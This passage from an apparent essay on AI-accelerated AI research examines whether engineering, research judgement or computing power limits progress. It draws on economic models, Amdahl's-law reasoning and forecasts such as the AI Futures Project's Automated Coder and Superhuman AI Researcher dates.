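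Kwa meant the model to be cautious. It allows no substitution between tasks, AI never automates all of them, and labour matters little compared with computing power. At 99% automation, labour is 100 times as productive. With a labour exponent of 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, this raises research output only by a factor of 3.2 if computing power stays the same. Research output in the model is still 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, because computing power and the workforce also grow.

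The model doesn't show that engineering is enough, however, because it doesn't separate engineering from research judgement. In the illustrative team, Decide and Design takes 15% of the time, so automating everything else would cover only 85% of the work. Reaching 99% would mean automating nearly all the judgement as well. The forecast therefore depends on judgement tasks following the same curve as coding tasks.

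Forecasts of when AI will automate coding alone are also uncertain. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project originally used METR's time horizon to predict when this would arrive. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. The estimate depends heavily on opinion. In the project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

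Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI sped up coding twofold, that the speedup minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The twofold estimate relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

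Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts show how AI could get much better at coding without fully automating AI research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AIs would have 50% time horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

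If engineering is enough to speed up research, the most valuable improvement would be in Build and Run tasks, especially in finishing ordinary ones reliably enough that nobody has to check or redo them. The strongest evidence against this position would be a company where agents did nearly all the coding and monitoring and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, but models improved no faster than before.

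### Is choosing and judging research the limit?

Economists call the tasks that hold back a whole process "weak links". For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, so the largest gains will come late.

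Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, support this view with US economic data. For a given task, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, while the tasks that remain with people hold back total output. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that in Jones and Tonetti's model, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

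Those dates are for the whole economy. They are a poor guide to when AI research will speed up, because AI companies can adopt new tools in weeks and already do most of their work on computers. But the reasoning still applies to them. If choosing projects is what limits progress, a company can automate most of its other work and gain relatively little.

The AI Futures Project also gives research judgement, or "taste", a central role, but expects AI to acquire it very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI researchers, even if it could hire the best people. Extending recent progress in a straight line to the research taste this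 requires gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They concluded that their model had been wrong, and when they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date moved to February 2027. Also requiring an effect of 1.2 in May made the date later, even though a lower figure in May implies faster growth since then, because simulations that reach 1.7 in November usually grow even faster than that.

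The project's forecast dates have changed a lot within a year. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had, partly because it allowed for smaller speedups before that point. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, Lifland expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Revising a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but this evidence is mostly redacted and concerns well-specified tasks. The straight-line method also assumes that taste improves along with general capability, but the few direct tests of agents' judgement have had mixed results.

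A speedup of 1.7 would also be hard to explain if judgement were a strict limit. Under Greenblatt's formula, it requires researchers to be about 3.7 times as fast, but the illustrative team would be only 2.5 times as fast even if Build and Run took no time. If the figure of 1.7 is right, agents may already be speeding up parts of Analyze, Decide or Design, or abundant coding may be making up for slower judgement. More computing power for experiments could also account for some of the increase.

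If judgement is the limit, improvement would matter most in Decide and in the part of Analyze that involves telling a real result from a false one. That view would be hard to defend if research became much faster while people still made all the important choices at their old pace. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold speedup. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the work that hasn't sped up used to take no more than about 8% of their time. The AI Futures Project's forecast would look much weaker if experts saw little improvement during 2027 in how well AI systems choose research projects.

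### Is computing power the limit?

Even excellent researchers can't learn much if they lack the computing power to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for inputs that must be used together, like left and right shoes, and above one for inputs that replace each other easily.

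Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. With raw computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, because companies bought much more computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. With the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models as the input, the elasticity was about zero. Those experiments had become more expensive as the models grew.

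The 27 yearly observations can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which makes the second result especially fragile.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to take the second version seriously. Much of the measured progress in software may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales, so small experiments might not reveal their value. But Epoch AI also suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and improving data may depend less on large experiments.

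Computing power may also explain part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But training compute is separate from the computing power that researchers use for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

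Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast if labour becomes four times as productive, but four times as fast if computing power for experiments also quadruples. But Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the size of the correction depends on how much computing power the company actually added.

Running the agents takes computing power too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and computers. For that to happen, agents would have to become able to do more research tasks and do each one with less computing power. If they only used less computing power per task, they would eventually run out of tasks they can do, and if they only became able to do more tasks, they would have to spread the same computing power over all of them.

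Tadepalli estimates a return on research effort for each kind of improvement. A return above one is enough to keep progress accelerating. The estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and both are very uncertain. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of all simulations.

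The higher figure treats tasks as equally hard for agents if they take people the same amount of time. Tadepalli uses how long tasks take people to convert METR's time horizons into a share of research tasks, so a ten-minute decision about which project to fund counts the same as a ten-minute bug fix. If agents are much worse at such decisions, the range of research tasks they can do is growing more slowly than the estimate implies. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which could limit progress.

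If computing power is the limit, the most valuable tasks would be those that get more out of each processor. In Design, the task is to find small experiments that reliably predict results in large models. If experiments a thousandth of the size were as informative as full-scale ones, a company could run a thousand times as many. In Build, the task is to make agents use less computing power, partly by improving inference code, at which OpenAI's agents still usually fail without help. The clearest evidence against a computing limit would be a company whose algorithms improved at an increasing rate while its computing power for experiments grew no faster than before.
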